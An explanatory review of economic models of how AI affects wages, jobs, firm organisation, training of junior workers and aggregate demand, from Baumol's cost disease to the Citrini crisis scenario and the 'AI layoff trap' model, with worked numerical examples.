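When something becomes cheaper but buyers do not want much more of it, they spend the savings elsewhere. One consequence is the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Employers in industries where productivity grows slowly have to match the pay offered elsewhere or lose staff, so their costs rise even though their methods have not changed. If people keep buying what these industries produce, the industries take a growing share of both jobs and spending.

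In a simple example, 100 lawyers handle cases that each need one file and one hearing. Each lawyer can prepare one file or conduct one hearing a day, so 50 prepare files, 50 attend hearings, and they finish 50 cases a day. If AI makes file preparation ten times as productive, about 9 lawyers can prepare enough files for the other 91, and output rises by 82%, to about 91 cases a day. Even if files took no time to prepare, the lawyers could complete only 100 cases a day, because each can conduct only one hearing.

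Employment moves to the task that AI did not improve. All 100 lawyers in this example still have work because clients want every case the lawyers can handle. If the number of cases were fixed at 50, about 45 lawyers would have to find other jobs. Baumol's reasoning explains where work goes within a fully employed economy, and it assumes that displaced workers find that work.

The cost disease also requires buyers to want the products of industries with fast and slow productivity growth in fairly fixed proportions. Bessen points out that unequal productivity growth cannot by itself explain the early rise of manufacturing. In the nineteenth century, output per worker grew by about 3% a year in cotton and steel and by somewhat less in corn, oats and wheat. Workers still moved into the faster-growing industries, because buyers bought much more cloth and steel as prices fell. The cost disease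 therefore describes AI's effects best where demand for the cheaper work is already saturated.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a growth model around the same kind of bottleneck, which they call a weak link. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so the scarcest tasks limit output however abundant the others become. As AI makes drafting and calculation abundant, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck and earn a larger share of income. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices almost instantly while people decide which matrix to invert.

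Weak links slow growth, but they also make automation more valuable over long periods. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no tasks after 1950. The tasks that people still did by hand would soon have limited the gains from better machines for the tasks already automated.

For their historical estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they themselves call "heroic". They also assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. They put the machines' lead in annual improvement at three percentage points or more in the March 2026 version of their paper, and at five in another version.

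Their forecasts depend on the assumed speed of automation. If AI continues the pattern of the private business sector since 1950, annual growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. No economy can do that, which suggests that the model has no bottlenecks left. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), published earlier in March 2026, quotes quite different figures, taken from a previous version, including output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks so seriously.

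In the weak-links model, as long as people still do some essential tasks, progress on the others brings large but limited gains, and those people are in demand. How long that lasts depends on which tasks AI fails to learn, which is an input to the model. Jones and Tonetti also treat inventions as new ways to perform a fixed list of tasks, because adding another essential task to a chain of weak links could reduce output. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, expect new tasks to raise both productivity and the demand for labour. A forecaster who combines the two models has to choose between these assumptions.

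### How displaced workers affect pay elsewhere

Acemoglu and colleagues summarise the competition from displaced workers with a "propagation matrix", a table that shows how a fall in demand for one group of workers changes the wages of every group. Its entries are large for pairs of groups that can easily do each other's work.

As a simplified example, suppose AI lowers the demand for claims clerks by enough to cut their wages by 10% if nobody changes jobs. Some clerks apply for receptionist jobs. If the matrix has 0.7 for the effect on clerks and 0.2 for the effect on receptionists, clerks' wages fall by 7% and receptionists' by 2%, even if receptionists have an exposure score of zero. Koca, whose model of how language models affect wages also allows people to change occupation, expects losses for workers who are not exposed to AI themselves but face more competition.

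Carpena and Galle reduce these responses to a short formula. Suppose technology lowers the cost of one occupation's output compared with another's. For small changes, the occupation's relative wage changes by the change in relative cost multiplied by

(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, ψ is the elasticity of buyers' demand, and κ is the elasticity of workers' movement between occupations. If σ = 2, ψ = 1 and κ = 1.5, the multiplier is 0.4, so a 10% fall in relative cost lowers the relative wage by about 4%. If buyers respond more strongly, with ψ = 3, the relative wage rises by about 4% instead. If workers change occupation much more easily, with κ = 9, either change shrinks to about 1%.

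Mobility therefore affects how unequal the outcome is, but not who gains. Carpena and Galle estimate mobility from past occupation changes among groups of US workers. They find that it tends to fall with age, and that people usually move more easily within routine or within non-routine work than between the two. On these estimates, an older clerk with mostly routine experience is among those least able to escape a fall in demand.

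When Carpena and Galle apply the full model to language models, total real income rises by 8.7% and real wages rise in every occupation. According to RFBerlin's summary of the work, *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, the employment share of scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, while that of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%. Pay rises least for technicians and administrative staff, because AI can do much of their work and substitutes for them fairly easily.

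The universal gain follows largely from the assumed size of the productivity shock. Carpena and Galle take that size from experiments on management consultants who used AI and scale it to other occupations by their exposure scores. They also borrow the values for substitution and demand from other research, since language models are too new for direct estimates. About half of the 8.7% comes from longer hours and higher employment rather than higher pay for the same work. Smaller productivity gains outside consulting, or slower moves between occupations, could leave some workers with lower real wages even in this model.

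### Why it matters which tasks AI takes

In the models discussed so far, losing tasks lowers demand for an occupation. It can also change who is able to do the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work was largely routine and looked equally vulnerable to computers 40 years ago. Accounting clerks' wages later rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

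Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the expertise each job still required. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with harder problems that fewer people could solve. Scanners and inventory systems took over the calculations that had required training, leaving inventory clerks with counting and stocking that many more people could do. Losing tasks reduces demand for workers, which tends to lower both pay and employment. When the expertise required changes, so does the supply of qualified workers, and pay and employment move in opposite directions.

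Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring a task's expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. The vocabulary measure is indirect, and other changes affected the same jobs. For instance, online retail greatly increased the demand for warehouse work, which must account for some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks. But higher demand alone would normally raise wages, and inventory clerks' wages fell, which suggests that easier entry mattered too.

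AI could raise or lower contract reviewers' pay, depending on which tasks it takes over. If AI only sorts documents and fills in templates, the remaining reviewers need more legal judgement and may earn more, but there will be fewer of them. If AI finds and explains the risks, people without a law degree may be able to do the rest, provided licensing rules allow it. Employment could then grow while pay falls.

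The effect can also differ between two people in the same job. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) assume that workers have to perform every task in their job, including those they are bad at. In one illustration, a job consists of four tasks that take up 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the time. When AI takes over the 20% task, the others expand in proportion, to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%.

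When a task is automated, a worker's pay depends more on skill at the tasks that remain. Suppose the automated task made up a fifth of the job, and one worker is about 65% more productive at it than at the other tasks, a difference of 0.5 in logarithms. Losing the task lowers that worker's wage by about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in logarithms, or roughly 10%. A colleague with the opposite strengths gains roughly 10%. These changes are in addition to any change in pay for the occupation as a whole.

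Nobody records workers' skill at each task, so Freund and Mann infer the distribution of skills from the jobs and wages of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. In their model, they automate the share of each kind of task that earlier exposure research rated as fully automatable. Moderate exposure raises pay on average because machines take over tasks that many workers were not especially good at, but high exposure lowers it because machines take over the tasks people chose the job for. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable.

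Freund and Mann's results have changed between versions. In August 2025, they reported that the main losers were specialists in processing information who left exposed office jobs. In the June 2026 results, the biggest gains and losses are among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose are "trapped", because AI has also lowered what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely move to. In both versions, people with the same exposure can fare very differently, and this general point seems safer than any particular account of who loses.

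Freund and Mann also assume that AI is only just cheap enough to replace people at each task. As with the $95 contract reviewer, the result is nearly full displacement with little saving to offset it. Better or cheaper AI would therefore lead to higher average wages for the same set of automated tasks. They hold workers' skills fixed, which rules out retraining.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, allow workers to learn on the job. In their model, AI can automate tasks, speed them up, and lower the skill they require, an effect they call simplification. For example, a less experienced worker might draft a competent memo with AI's help. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%.

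Almost all of the fall in inequality comes from simplification, while automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages. Simplification lets people move into better jobs that they previously lacked the skills for, which holds down pay in those jobs and makes workers scarcer in the jobs they leave. As a result, the occupations that grow most are often those whose relative wages fall most, as with the inventory clerks. Verbal skills lose the most value, and graduates in some subjects, including law, lose out. People build skills by doing demanding work, so easier tasks also mean that workers learn less over their careers, which offsets some of the gain.

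Carpena and Galle, Freund and Mann, and Althoff and Reichardt all find that lower earners benefit more from AI than higher earners. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because all three teams use exposure scores, or new ratings modelled on them, that place AI's abilities mainly in desk work, where pay is above average. They also disagree about the mechanism. Freund and Mann find a mild reduction in inequality even without simplification, whereas Althoff and Reichardt find that little of the reduction comes from anything else. Acemoglu started from similar scores and expected AI to increase inequality, so the scores alone do not determine the result.

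The weakest assumption in Althoff and Reichardt's forecast is that everyone uses AI. Surveys show lower-skilled workers adopting it more slowly. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs that match those surveys, the fall in the wage ratio shrinks from 24% to 15%, and the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Costs inferred from a technology's first years are probably too high for later years, when the tools are easier to use and more colleagues know how they work. Even so, the speed of adoption affects average pay in this model more than anything an exposure score measures.

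## Models of how firms reorganise and train people

Most of the models above let a firm decide about each task separately. In an office, though, one person's output is usually someone else's input, and whenever work changes hands, somebody has to explain it or check it. A firm that adopts AI therefore also decides which tasks belong together, how to divide them into jobs, and who gets to learn the work, and exposure scores contain no information about these decisions.

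### When one step depends on the next

Suppose a contract review has three steps: finding the unusual clauses, comparing them with the client's policy, and drafting a list of risks. AI does the first and third steps without help. A lawyer can do the comparison in 4 minutes, but needs 6 minutes to correct the AI's version. Each time the work passes between the lawyer and the AI, the lawyer also spends 3 minutes catching up on it or writing instructions. If the lawyer does the comparison, the review takes 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 minutes of the lawyer's time. If AI does everything, it takes 6. The firm therefore automates the comparison even though the lawyer does it better, because AI does the steps on either side and keeping the lawyer in the middle would require two handoffs.

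*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. When AI does several steps in a row (a chain), the person checks only the last one. Putting more steps in a chain reduces the number of results to check, but the chain fails more often because AI has to get every step right. If a check takes *t* minutes and AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the chain takes an average of *t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃) minutes of human time.

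Their main example has these values, read here as minutes:

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, steps 1 and 2 take less human time by hand, since using AI would require 26.3 minutes for step 1 and 11.7 for step 2. Only step 3 takes less time with AI, at 4.4 minutes. Choosing the faster method for each step gives a total of 35.4 minutes, while having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. Step 2 alone takes about half as long by hand as with AI, but doing it by hand would break the chain, and step 1 would again take 25 minutes.

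The model's most doubtful assumption is that a check of the final output catches every error from every step. In the same example, the chain succeeds only about one time in four, so the worker has to reject roughly three drafts for each one that passes, using only a 4-minute check. A lawyer reading a list of risks cannot tell from it that the AI system missed a clause on page 40. Where early errors stay hidden in the finished work, the firm must check the steps in between or accept more mistakes, which makes long chains much less worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues point out that the logic still holds if longer chains take longer to check, provided the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step, but this does not address the errors a check misses.

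The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, AI is not worth using, and the work takes 28 minutes by hand. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, the firm chains them and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. An exposure index would give both orderings the same score.

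To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the 2023 exposure scores with records of which tasks people give to Claude, then added the order in which workers do the tasks. People used AI for consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those where the exposed steps were scattered used AI less. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the O\*NET occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. These patterns are consistent with chaining but don't prove it, because people who already have Claude open for one step may carry on to the next whether or not they skip the checks in between.

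### Redrawing the boundaries of jobs

Over a longer period, firms can also change how they divide tasks among workers. In the chaining model, a job's pay rises with every skill it requires, and the firm pays that rate even for time spent on easy work. Narrow jobs avoid this waste, but each boundary between jobs adds a hand-off.

Suppose a junior lawyer at the law firm costs $1 a minute and a senior lawyer $4. The junior spends 60 minutes reading a contract and 15 explaining the findings, and the senior spends 20 deciding what to advise. The review costs $75 + $80 = $155. AI then halves the reading time, cutting the cost to $125. But the firm could give the AI's findings straight to the senior lawyer, who would need 25 minutes instead of 20 because nobody has explained them. That would cost $100, so the firm drops the junior's part of the review. Counting replaceable tasks would show a loss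 of 30 junior minutes, but the reorganised firm has cut all 75 and added 5 senior minutes.

If AI instead wrote such clear summaries that hand-offs took almost no time, the firm could divide the work among more specialists. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. An earlier version of their work, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people might earn a living by judging work they could not do themselves. Its example is the record producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for confidence in his taste. Rubin is unusual, however, because few people can charge for taste alone.

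Job advertisements give some sign that employers are redrawing beginners' jobs. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the new skills requested in entry-level postings were ones usually associated with experienced workers, compared with 7% in the least exposed occupations, according to figures from the consultancy PwC reported by Fortune (2026). Openings for these redrawn roles have grown by 35% since 2019, while traditional entry-level openings have shrunk by 10%. Advertisements show what employers want, which may differ from what the people they hire end up doing, and the growth figures start three years before ChatGPT. Still, the direction matches the example, in which the simple half of a junior job goes first and the employer wants someone who can already do the rest.

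### Freed time and the quality of the remaining work

Automating part of a job can also make the worker more valuable. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to automation in 2026. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time and does each task better by spending more time on it.

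Suppose a legal opinion consists of four tasks, and a lawyer who divides the day equally among them does each at a quality of 0.8. If the qualities multiply, the opinion is worth 0.8⁴, or 0.41 of a perfect one. AI then takes over one task and also does it at 0.8. The lawyer uses the freed time to raise the other three to 0.9, so the opinion is now worth 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58, a gain of 42%. An exposure index would show only that a quarter of the job is exposed.

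The gain can reverse abruptly. Suppose AI improves until it does three of the tasks at 0.9, and the lawyer spends the whole day on the fourth and reaches 0.98. The opinion is worth 0.71 with the lawyer and nothing without, because AI can't do the fourth task. If AI then learns to do that task at 0.9 too, it can produce an opinion worth 0.66 alone, and the lawyer's contribution falls from all of the opinion's value to about 8%. Rising pay in an occupation that AI has partly automated is therefore weak evidence that the occupation is safe.

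All this depends on what the firm does with the freed time. If clients pay for better opinions, the lawyer can spend the time improving them. If clients want an adequate opinion at a lower price, the firm will give each lawyer a third more cases, and whether it keeps all its lawyers depends on the demand response described earlier. The O-ring result seems most likely to hold where small mistakes are very expensive, as in a merger or an appeal, and least likely to hold for routine leases.

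### Who handles routine work and who handles exceptions

In the chaining and O-ring models, the people in a firm differ mainly in which tasks they do. In most professional firms they also differ in how much they know, and they pass difficult cases upward. Luis Garicano modelled such firms in 2000 as knowledge hierarchies. Workers handle the problems they can solve and refer the rest to more knowledgeable "solvers", who deal only with these exceptions.

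For example, suppose juniors can solve 60% of cases and an expert 90%, and a request for help takes the expert a quarter of the time a case takes. Ten juniors working on one case each send the expert four requests, which fill the expert's time exactly. Together the eleven people solve nine cases, compared with 6.9 if they worked separately. They solve more because the expert's time, which is the bottleneck, isn't spent on routine work.

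Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI agents to this kind of firm. In their model, autonomous AI can handle cases by itself and give people advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. Basic autonomous AI has as much knowledge as the workers had, and advanced autonomous AI has as much as the solvers had.

In the model, basic autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people and hurts the least knowledgeable, because the best experts can supervise AI agents instead of juniors. In the example, ten agents that solve 60% of cases need as much help as ten juniors. The juniors then compete with the price of computing and lose their best adviser. If the most knowledgeable person still available to them can solve only 75% of cases, they complete 7.5 cases out of ten with that person's help, instead of nine. Their new adviser may well be a former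 worker, since the most capable workers move up into problem-solving.

Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. The least knowledgeable workers take their difficult cases to AI, which is cheaper than a human expert, so the weakest of the former problem solvers have to go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable workers gain because they get better help than they could afford before, and the most knowledgeable gain because they have excellent AI agents to do their routine work.

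Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most. It answers their questions without competing for their cases, and it is cheap because it has no other use. It competes with experts in giving advice but cannot take over routine work. A government that required a person to handle every case would therefore get lower total output than with autonomous AI, but a more equal distribution of it.

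Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to reconcile two sets of studies. In many experiments, AI assistants helped weaker workers most, as their model predicts for AI that only advises. Other studies found that AI complements skilled workers and replaces less skilled ones, as the model predicts for basic autonomous AI. If Ide and Talamàs are right, experiments with chat assistants are a poor guide to the effects of agents that complete whole assignments, because those agents could benefit different workers within the same occupation.

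The evidence on reorganisation is thin. Ide and Talamàs cite research in which junior investment bankers worked at a greater distance from senior partners once AI did tasks that used to involve them. They also cite a 2022 survey in which merger lawyers said that AI document review had freed juniors for client work and legal analysis, but the survey came from Litera, which sells software to law firms. The model also gives every AI agent a single level of knowledge, whereas real systems are uneven. A system that drafts like a partner but sometimes invents a citation can't be classed as simply basic or advanced.

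### Why gains can arrive late

Reorganising takes time and money, which delays the benefits. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology first has to design new procedures, retrain its staff and rebuild its data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly do not count the new procedures as an asset, so measured productivity falls at first and later rises by more than the technology alone would justify. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

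If a firm with 100 employees, each producing one unit of output, assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the redesign is a valuable investment. When the ten return to their usual work, the new procedures raise output to 115. Measured productivity is then 28% above its low point, but the statistics omit the investment that produced the gain. Someone who measured the firm only during the redesign would conclude that AI makes it less productive.

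Demirer and colleagues find another reason for delay. In a two-step example, they raise the quality of AI from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI, so improvements save no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step only, and the time per unit falls from 14 minutes to a little over 10. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes as quality reaches 1. A firm that tested AI at 0.9 and extended the trend in a straight line would badly underestimate the time saved by further improvement.

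They present this as an explanation of the J-curve, but it explains only the late rise in productivity. Because reorganising is free in their model, better AI never makes a firm less productive, even temporarily. The early dip comes from the cost of reorganising, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson emphasise.

A recent experiment supports the claim that reorganisation matters. Demirer and colleagues describe work by Kim and co-authors (2026), who gave startups the same AI tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. They found evidence that AI helps firms mainly when they also reorganise. But startups have few old procedures to replace, so they are the firms least likely to show the dip, and a large insurer would be a harder test. The J-curve is also difficult to refute early on, because disappointing early figures could come from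 a technology that needs years of reorganisation or from one that is not very useful.

### What beginners stop learning

A firm that redesigns its junior jobs may also reduce its future supply of experts. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models this for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot fully put into words but can learn by working beside someone who has it. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice who works for an expert reaches that expert's level of skill in the next period. The economy grows because the best experts pass their skill to several novices at once.

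In this model, automation can slow growth even if it leaves the number of entry-level jobs unchanged. Suppose a partner with a skill of 100 needs ten juniors, and AI then does half of their work. The partner keeps five juniors and produces as much as before. The other five go to work for a partner with a skill of 60, who previously could not attract any juniors. Output immediately rises from 100 to 160. But juniors acquire the skill of the partner they work for, so average skill in the next generation falls from 100 to 80, a decline that a survey of junior employment would not detect.

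In an ideal market, novices could prevent this by borrowing against their future earnings to pay to keep a place with the best partner, which is worth a great deal over a career. But lenders cannot repossess skill, and most novices have no savings. They can only offer to work long hours for less than they produce, and AI lowers the value of that labour. The best experts have no reason to consider the income their trainees would have earned later, so firms may automate more entry-level work than is good for the economy as a whole. Ide sets the lowest possible wage at zero. Minimum-wage laws set it higher, so novices can give up even less pay in exchange for training.

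In this model, firms can avoid the harm if AI also saves the partner's supervision time. The partner may then run three projects with five juniors each, training fifteen people instead of ten, which speeds up growth. New tasks that need junior staff have the same benefit. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI, in which junior employment has weakened in exposed occupations, fits displacement better than this growth in scale. But that evidence does not include the juniors' next employers, and Ide has only anecdotes of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to recruit them. Older research shows that a young worker's first employer can affect earnings for many years. This makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that AI has triggered it.

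### Whether people still choose the long careers

In Ide's model, all novices want the best training they can get. In *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), young people instead choose between a career that rewards experience and one that does not. In the first, workers do junior tasks when young and senior tasks when older. AI can replace juniors but not seniors. As junior work gets cheaper, senior work becomes more valuable, so pay falls early in the career and rises later.

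A calculation with their wage formulas shows why this matters. It assumes that seniors receive 60% of the output and juniors 40%, that junior and senior pay total $100,000 before automation, and that a young person values money received in the senior period a third less than money received now.

| Cost of AI compared with junior pay | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
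| No automation | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% cheaper | $38,000 | $62,100 | $79,400 |
| 50% cheaper | $20,000 | $95,200 | $83,500 |

When AI is only slightly cheaper than juniors, total pay hardly changes but more of it comes late, so the career attracts fewer people. Those who choose other work would have produced more over their lives in the experience-based career, so long-run output falls. When AI is much cheaper, the productivity gain outweighs this loss. Automation does the most harm when it is barely profitable, as with the $95 contract reviewer.

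Asriyan and colleagues get this result in a model with no market failure, where everyone can borrow and wages reflect what people produce. Workers who are already senior when AI arrives gain because their pay rises and they never had to accept low pay as juniors. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would make someone worse off, most obviously these senior workers. In Ide's model, by contrast, juniors would pay for training if they could, so a subsidy could replace the missing transaction. The two models can therefore predict the same shortage of experts but support different policies, because they make different assumptions about whether young people can finance their own training.

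Career choice makes the loss worse here, but a rise in the price of senior work could soften it. The basic model rules this out because both careers produce the same good. In law or accounting, a shortage of seniors would probably raise fees, and higher fees would bring some people back. The effect also depends on which part of a career AI takes over. By the same reasoning, AI that replaced seniors would lower pay late in the career and raise it early on, and the career would attract more beginners.

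Evidence from American industries that adopted robots supports the mechanism. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of workers rose, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. Asriyan and colleagues estimate that robots raised total output, but that people leaving the labour force cancelled almost all of the growth in GDP. Robots replaced manual work, which may take only a few months to learn, so the effects could be stronger in professions that require long training.

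Automation can also remove steps higher up the career ladder. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's research journal, describes a study in which rising wages added about $16,100 to workers' expected lifetime earnings between 2000 and 2016, while slower career progression subtracted almost $12,500. Pinar Yildirim describes the typical problem as "a missing middle rung of the career ladder". Better chances of moving up were also associated with more people going to college, as one would expect if young people consider the whole career before investing in it. These figures predate generative AI, but they show why wages in current jobs can make workers' prospects look better than they are.

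### Whether AI can teach

The models of lost training assume that people learn by doing junior work or by working beside an expert. AI might offer another way to learn. A beginner can ask it to explain a clause at any hour, compare ten versions of a draft, or practise a negotiation without risking a client's money. Much junior work teaches little, and a trainee who no longer numbers exhibits may have more time for drafting. Ide's basic model treats all junior tasks as equally useful for learning, though an extension allows for some that teach nothing. If AI mainly takes over those tasks, little training is lost.

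Ide and Talamàs raise a difficulty for this reply, though they were not writing about teaching. AI learns tacit skills from examples and stores them in a form that machines can use but people cannot read. An AI system may handle a negotiation well without being able to explain why its approach works. But human experts have the same problem, which is why apprentices learn by watching. Ide's result depends on good mentors being scarce, and that scarcity would matter much less if watching AI handle hundreds of cases taught people as well as watching a partner handle a few.

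Even if AI teaches well, beginners may not be the ones who learn from it. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports a survey in which experienced workers used AI intensively to train themselves for promotion. The researchers expect AI to widen pay gaps if it mainly helps people who are already motivated to learn. A survey of how people use AI can't show how much they learn from it. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how well people work without AI after a year of using it and after a year of not using it.

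## Whether layoffs can reduce spending across the economy

Laid-off workers are also customers, and if enough of them cut their spending, firms that never used AI could lose sales. The models of occupations and firms described so far mostly rule out this third-order effect by assuming that someone buys whatever the economy produces, and most simulations of the whole economy also leave it out. Economists disagree about whether the effect could be large enough to turn a rise in productivity into a recession.

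### The Citrini scenario

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), an essay by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, brought the idea to a wide audience in February 2026. The essay is written as a fictional memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

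In the imagined scenario, firms replace office workers with AI agents and spend part of the savings on more AI. One example is a company that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs have fallen even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so it has no reason to stop when sales are weak. The displaced workers take worse jobs, like the product manager who goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 driving for Uber, and the added competition lowers pay for people already doing that work. Both groups spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and replace more staff to protect their profits.

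Citrini expects spending to fall by more than employment, because the best-paid tenth of Americans account for over half of consumer spending. In the scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Credit losses then deepen the recession. Software companies lose customers and default on private loans, some of which life insurers funded with people's retirement savings. Investors also begin to doubt the safety of the $13 trillion of US home mortgages, because borrowers with excellent credit records no longer have the incomes on which banks based the loans. Citrini argues that interest-rate cuts could ease the financial losses but not the layoffs, because cheap AI causes the layoffs.

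Share prices fell after the essay appeared. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that the Dow Jones index moved 821 points, and that DoorDash fell 6.6%, the investment firm KKR 9% and IBM nearly 13%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. IBM's fall had another likely cause, since Anthropic had just announced that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language that many IBM customers still use. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, attributes the sell-off mainly to sentiment, because he thinks analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had probably already considered AI.

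Smith's more serious objection is that the essay has no explicit economic model, so readers cannot see which assumptions cause the crash. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, adds that Citrini generalises from a handful of software companies to an economy of 160 million workers and 6 million firms. Bloch, in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, starts from the same premise and imagines the opposite ending. To choose between the two stories, a reader would need to know how much displaced workers earn in their next jobs, how much owners spend, and how far prices fall.

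### The layoff trap

About a week later, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) published *The AI Layoff Trap*, a formal model of why firms would keep automating even if they could all see that they were destroying their own customers' incomes.

In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI, and every automated task means one layoff. The layoff saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of AI. It also reduces spending on the product by ℓ, the income the worker doesn't recover multiplied by the share of income that workers spend on the product. Each further task costs more to integrate than the last, and *k* measures how quickly that cost rises.

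A firm keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost spending, because its rivals bear the rest. It therefore automates a share of tasks equal to

(*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*.

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and automate only (*s* − ℓ) / *k*.

In an illustrative case, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30 per task, so *s* is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay and workers spend half their income on the product, so ℓ is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With *k* set to 1, the formulas give these results:

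| Who decides | Tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income, as a share of income without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms jointly | 35% | +0.061 | 76% |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | +0.046 | 63% |
| Seven competing firms | 65% | +0.016 | 55% |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | 0 | 51% |

With very many firms, owners end up no better off than if AI did not exist, and workers lose almost half their income. Firms automate even if they foresee this, because each earns more by automating regardless of what its rivals do. An agreement to limit automation would fail for the same reason. The joint optimum is the best outcome for owners but not for workers, whose money income is highest with no automation.

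Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on rivals, ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*). In the example, the tax is 0.175 with two firms and 0.35, or half the saving, with very many firms. Neither a profit tax nor a universal basic income would change how much firms automate. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profit however much they automate, and a basic income pays everyone the same amount, so each layoff would still remove as much spending as before.

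### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recovered 80% of their pay instead of 30%, ℓ would be 0.10, and very many firms would exceed the joint optimum by 10 percentage points instead of 35. With full recovery the gap would disappear, and if new tasks led to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Citrini's product manager keeps 25% of her salary, which is close to the model's 30%, but she is fictional. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers suffer large, lasting losses of earnings. This research makes full recovery unlikely but does not establish a figure as low as 30%.

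The basic model also holds wages fixed. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let layoffs push wages down, automation saves less, and the gap narrows but does not close. If the wage in the example fell to 0.8, a market with very many firms would automate 50% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 22%. In this extension, however, lower wages do not raise the share of income that displaced workers recover. In practice, cheaper labour would encourage other employers to hire, which is the main way falling wages could restore employment.

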